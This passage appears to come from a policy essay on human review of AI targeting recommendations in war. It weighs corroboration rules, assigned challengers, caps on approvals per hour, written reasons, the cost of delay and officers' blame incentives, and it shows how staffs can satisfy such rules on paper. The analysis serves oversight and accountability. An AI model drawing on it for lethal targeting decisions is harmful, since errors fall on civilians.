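A rule that no strike may rest on a single recommendation is the most direct protection against commission errors. The amount of protection depends on the base rate and on whether the second source is independent, meaning no more likely to be wrong when the first is wrong.

The earlier detector classifies 95% of both hostile and harmless objects correctly. An independent source might confirm 90% of hostile objects and wrongly confirm 10% of harmless ones. A source that shares most of the detector's errors might also confirm 90% of hostile objects but wrongly confirm 80% of the harmless ones that the detector flagged.

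| Hostile objects per 1,000 | Alert alone is right | With an independent source | With a source that shares its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 20 | 28% | 78% | 30% |
| 2 | 4% | 26% | 4% |

Under the same two-source rule, confirmed alerts are almost certainly right in the first row, but three in four are wrong in the last. Doctrine should therefore set the required probability that a confirmed alert is right, and derive the number of sources from that. For very rare objects, such as nuclear components on a merchant ship, two sources may be far too few.

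As the last column shows, a staff can satisfy the rule on paper with a second report that draws on the same database entry or intercept as the first. The Chinese ship report combined several kinds of intelligence, but one chatbot had interpreted all of them. A useful rule would require the staff to name the sensor, date and analyst behind each source, so that a reviewer can see whether the sources overlap.

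Corroborating each of the 68 alerts in the middle row with one 15-minute drone pass would take 17 hours of flying, and the second source would fail to confirm about two of the 19 real launchers.

### A named challenger

A commander can assign one staff member to argue against the software. That person looks for the most plausible innocent explanation for what the software flagged and presents it before the commander decides. Because this is an assigned duty, a junior officer doesn't need unusual courage to voice a doubt.

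The case for using a challenger rests on analogy. Physicians caught more deliberately planted errors when a display warned them about doubtful recommendations, and people who formed their own view before seeing an AI's advice made mistakes that were less alike. Both findings suggest that the challenger should study the evidence before seeing the recommendation, but they don't show that a targeting officer would listen to the challenger.

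If each challenge took ten minutes, a headquarters that approved 1,000 targets in a day would need about 21 challengers working eight-hour shifts. According to CSET, a team of about the same size, 20 people, used Maven to do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. A smaller unit could challenge every strike that puts many civilians at risk and a random sample of the rest.

Staffs get used to ritual objections. A challenger who objects to everything is as uninformative as one who never objects. If the officer being challenged also writes the challenger's next appraisal, the challenger will learn to object politely and briefly. Commanders could rotate the role, let the challenger order one more drone pass without permission, and count how many deliberately inserted errors each challenger finds.

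### Limits on approvals per hour

Doctrine should limit how many recommendations a person can approve per hour, so that reviewers have enough time to reach the right decision without the software. One Israeli officer described a pace of 20 seconds per recommendation for the Lavender targeting system. At that pace, a person could approve 180 an hour. A limit of 12 an hour would leave five minutes for each.

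The evidence supports the purpose of limiting review speed better than it supports any particular limit. The time limit in the Wharton experiments lowered people's unaided accuracy, but neither that limit nor the interruptions in the prescribing experiment made people follow wrong advice more often. More time may therefore do little unless reviewers also have something to examine. Each army would have to set its own limit on review speed by measuring how many inserted errors reviewers catch at different speeds.

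One person can review a thousand recommendations in less than six hours at 20 seconds each. At five minutes each, the work takes 83 hours, or about 11 people on eight-hour shifts. Without enough reviewers, a queue builds up, and the commander has to decide which targets to leave alone. It is better for the commander to make that choice than for a tired captain to make it by skimming the recommendations.

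By itself, an hourly limit on approvals is easy to evade. A reviewer allowed 12 targets an hour can approve them all in four minutes, or count a package of forty buildings as one recommendation. The limit has to count each object separately, and supervisors should check how long the reviewer had each one open.

### Reasons for saying yes

Many procedures require people to justify only a refusal. The counter-drone memorandum, for instance, requires a signed explanation for any rejected request. This asymmetry makes sense there because the memorandum covers equipment approvals and its stated purpose is to remove obstacles. In targeting, it would make accepting a recommendation the easy choice for a tired officer with no firm opinion.

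Asking officers for a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation removes that difference. It also records why an officer agreed with the system, which the Senate draft would not do because it covers only the system's logic. After a bad strike, investigators could then tell whether the officer had looked at the image or just clicked to accept.

Writing a reason takes perhaps a minute, but within a week everyone may be pasting "consistent with available intelligence". A narrower question, such as which observation would have led the officer to refuse, is harder to answer without looking at the evidence. However, writing a reason can make people more attached to a wrong answer, and there is little direct evidence that such requirements improve decisions.

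### What the rules would cost together

The table compares the rules for a headquarters that receives 200 recommendations a day. The times are guesses.

| Rule | Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Named tasks and conditions | Testers do most of the work beforehand | Little |
| Suspension | 50 checks a week, half an hour each | 4 staff hours |
| Second source | One 15-minute drone pass each | 50 flying hours |
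| Challenger | Ten minutes each | 33 staff hours |
| Hourly limit | 12 an hour | 17 staff hours |
| Written reasons | One minute each | 3 staff hours |

Authorisation and suspension are probably the best place to start. They take little effort per recommendation, and they produce the accuracy figures that the other rules depend on. A unit that lacks the resources to get a second source for everything could require one wherever the authorised accuracy is lower than the commander demands. Written reasons take little enough effort to be worth trying, though they are also the easiest to fake.

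### The case for tempo

Following the rules above takes time, and in war delay can also kill people. A launcher that escapes may fire on a town an hour later. Under the counter-drone memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by CSET, said in March 2026 that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, while humans still make the final decisions. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that policy must take account of what adversaries are doing, because American forces will have to respond to their new capabilities.

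Checking recommendations before striking can let many targets escape. Suppose a launcher stays in one place for an hour on average, with the same chance of leaving at any moment, and 90 of 100 recommended targets are launchers. A unit that strikes at once hits 90 launchers and ten other vehicles. If it first spends 15 minutes on a check that catches six of the ten errors, it hits four other vehicles but only about 70 launchers, because the rest have left. More than three launchers escape for every wrongful strike the check prevents.

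Another argument against requiring a challenger and a drone is that it would undermine delegated authority. Armies let junior commanders decide because those commanders see things that headquarters can't, and because communications fail. A captain with six soldiers can't spare one as a challenger and may have no drone. If doctrine requires both, decisions will move up to headquarters that have enough staff but can't see what the captain sees. The human process that the rules protect also isn't especially safe. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, misread a display that was correct.

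This argument is strong where targets move or missiles are already in the air, but even there its force depends on the stakes. With the earlier values, where a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed launcher, the 15-minute check is worth making. It stops being worthwhile once a missed launcher is more than about 30% as bad as a wrongful strike, which is quite possible if the launcher threatens a barracks.

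The argument is far weaker for buildings. A school or a command post will be in the same place in 15 minutes, and usually next month. Planners may lose surprise if they wait after a war has begun, but they can vet fixed targets before it begins. The same headquarters could sensibly have one rule for launchers and a much slower one for buildings.

Checks also use up less of the time saved than the argument implies. If software cuts a six-hour process to 30 seconds, adding a five-minute check still leaves the process about 65 times faster than before. The main constraint is staff, and some of the people the software frees could do the checking.

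High tempo also lets errors accumulate. When a unit strikes 1,000 targets in a day and learns the results a day later, a 3% error rate means 30 wrongful strikes before anyone can react to the first. If most of them share a single cause, such as an old database, a slower start would have exposed it earlier. IAPS adds that such software increases the pace while producing recommendations that are hard to verify under time pressure, so it can create the hurry that people then use to excuse the lack of checking.

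Commanders can still delegate under most of these rules if they make the necessary judgements earlier. A commander can tell the captain in advance where the aid is reliable, which targets need a second look, and when the captain may skip that second look. Missile-defence crews need this guidance most because no one can corroborate anything in the last twenty seconds. Without the aid's accuracy figures, a captain with the authority to strike can only guess when to trust it.

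### Blame and promotion

An officer can hold perfectly calibrated beliefs and still follow bad advice, because the officer's career depends on what superiors punish. Let $q$ be the chance that the advice is right, $B_f$ the blame for following wrong advice, and $B_o$ the blame for overriding right advice. An officer who cares only about avoiding blame overrides when

$$q < \frac{B_f}{B_f + B_o}$$

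If overriding good advice and following bad advice earn equal blame, the officer overrides whenever the advice is probably wrong. If a mistaken override earns four times as much blame as following bad advice, the officer overrides only when $q$, the probability that the advice is right, is below 20%, and so will follow advice they believe is 70% likely to be wrong. If a wrongful strike earns four times as much blame as a mistaken override, the officer refuses advice they believe is 75% likely to be right. Observers would call the officer biased toward automation in the second case and averse to it in the third, though the officer has not misjudged the software in either.

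Real officers care about much more than blame, and there is little direct evidence on how strongly these pressures act on them. The pressures probably don't all push in the same direction. Missed launchers seldom lead to inquiries, which favours refusal. But in a campaign where superiors count targets struck, an officer with a low count may worry more about the next promotion board than about an investigation that might come years later. And because the Pentagon has long delayed publishing its findings on Minab, other officers can't learn from them which conduct it would punish.

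Formal policy places responsibility on people. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that operators and their commanders, not the software, are answerable for using AI lawfully. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, describes NSPM-11 as placing accountability for AI use within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But NSPM-11's clause on commanders' accountability lists only obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and doesn't mention the accuracy of targeting advice.

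Holding operators responsible is fair only if they could have acted differently. An officer with 20 seconds and no second image couldn't have, and the threat of punishment will make officers in that position either approve everything procedure allows or refuse everything doubtful. Commanders can improve the incentives by judging a decision on what the officer knew at the time. Someone who overrode an aid in clutter, where the aid is usually worse, made a good decision even if a launcher got away. Appraisals could also use the logs to credit justified overrides and justified acceptances equally. Near-miss reports should go to people who don't write those appraisals, or few officers will file them.

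### Who has to know how good the system is?

Research on trust concentrates on the person using the algorithm, but often someone else's belief about its reliability matters most. According to the officers' account of Lavender, for example, the commanders' belief mattered most because they accepted a known error rate and the reviewers only applied that decision.

| Role | What they need to know | What they decide |
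|---|---|---|
| Senior commander | Error rate in each condition, expected number of wrongful strikes, share of errors that review catches | Acceptable risk, staffing, pace |
| Targeting officer | How far the sources overlap, how old the data is | Whether to approve or ask for more |
| Legal adviser | Whether the checks in the order really took place | Whether the staff took the required precautions |
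| Operator | Which conditions and visible signs mean trouble | Whether to pass on a recommendation |

Senior commanders need to know how review changes with the pace they set, because a figure from a trial with five minutes per target is a poor guide to a night with 20 seconds per target. They also need to know which functions the software lacks, such as a check for outdated entries, though they don't need to recognise a doubtful box themselves. Subordinates can't correct a commander's mistaken belief by being careful, and may have no way to report it.

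Commanders should also see the threshold as a number of people, not only as a percentage. A commander who accepts a 5% error rate from a process that yields a hundred targets a year accepts five mistakes a year. At fifty targets a day, the same rate means more than 900. Doctrine could require the commander to sign for the expected number of mistakes, and to sign again whenever the software, the conditions or the pace changes.
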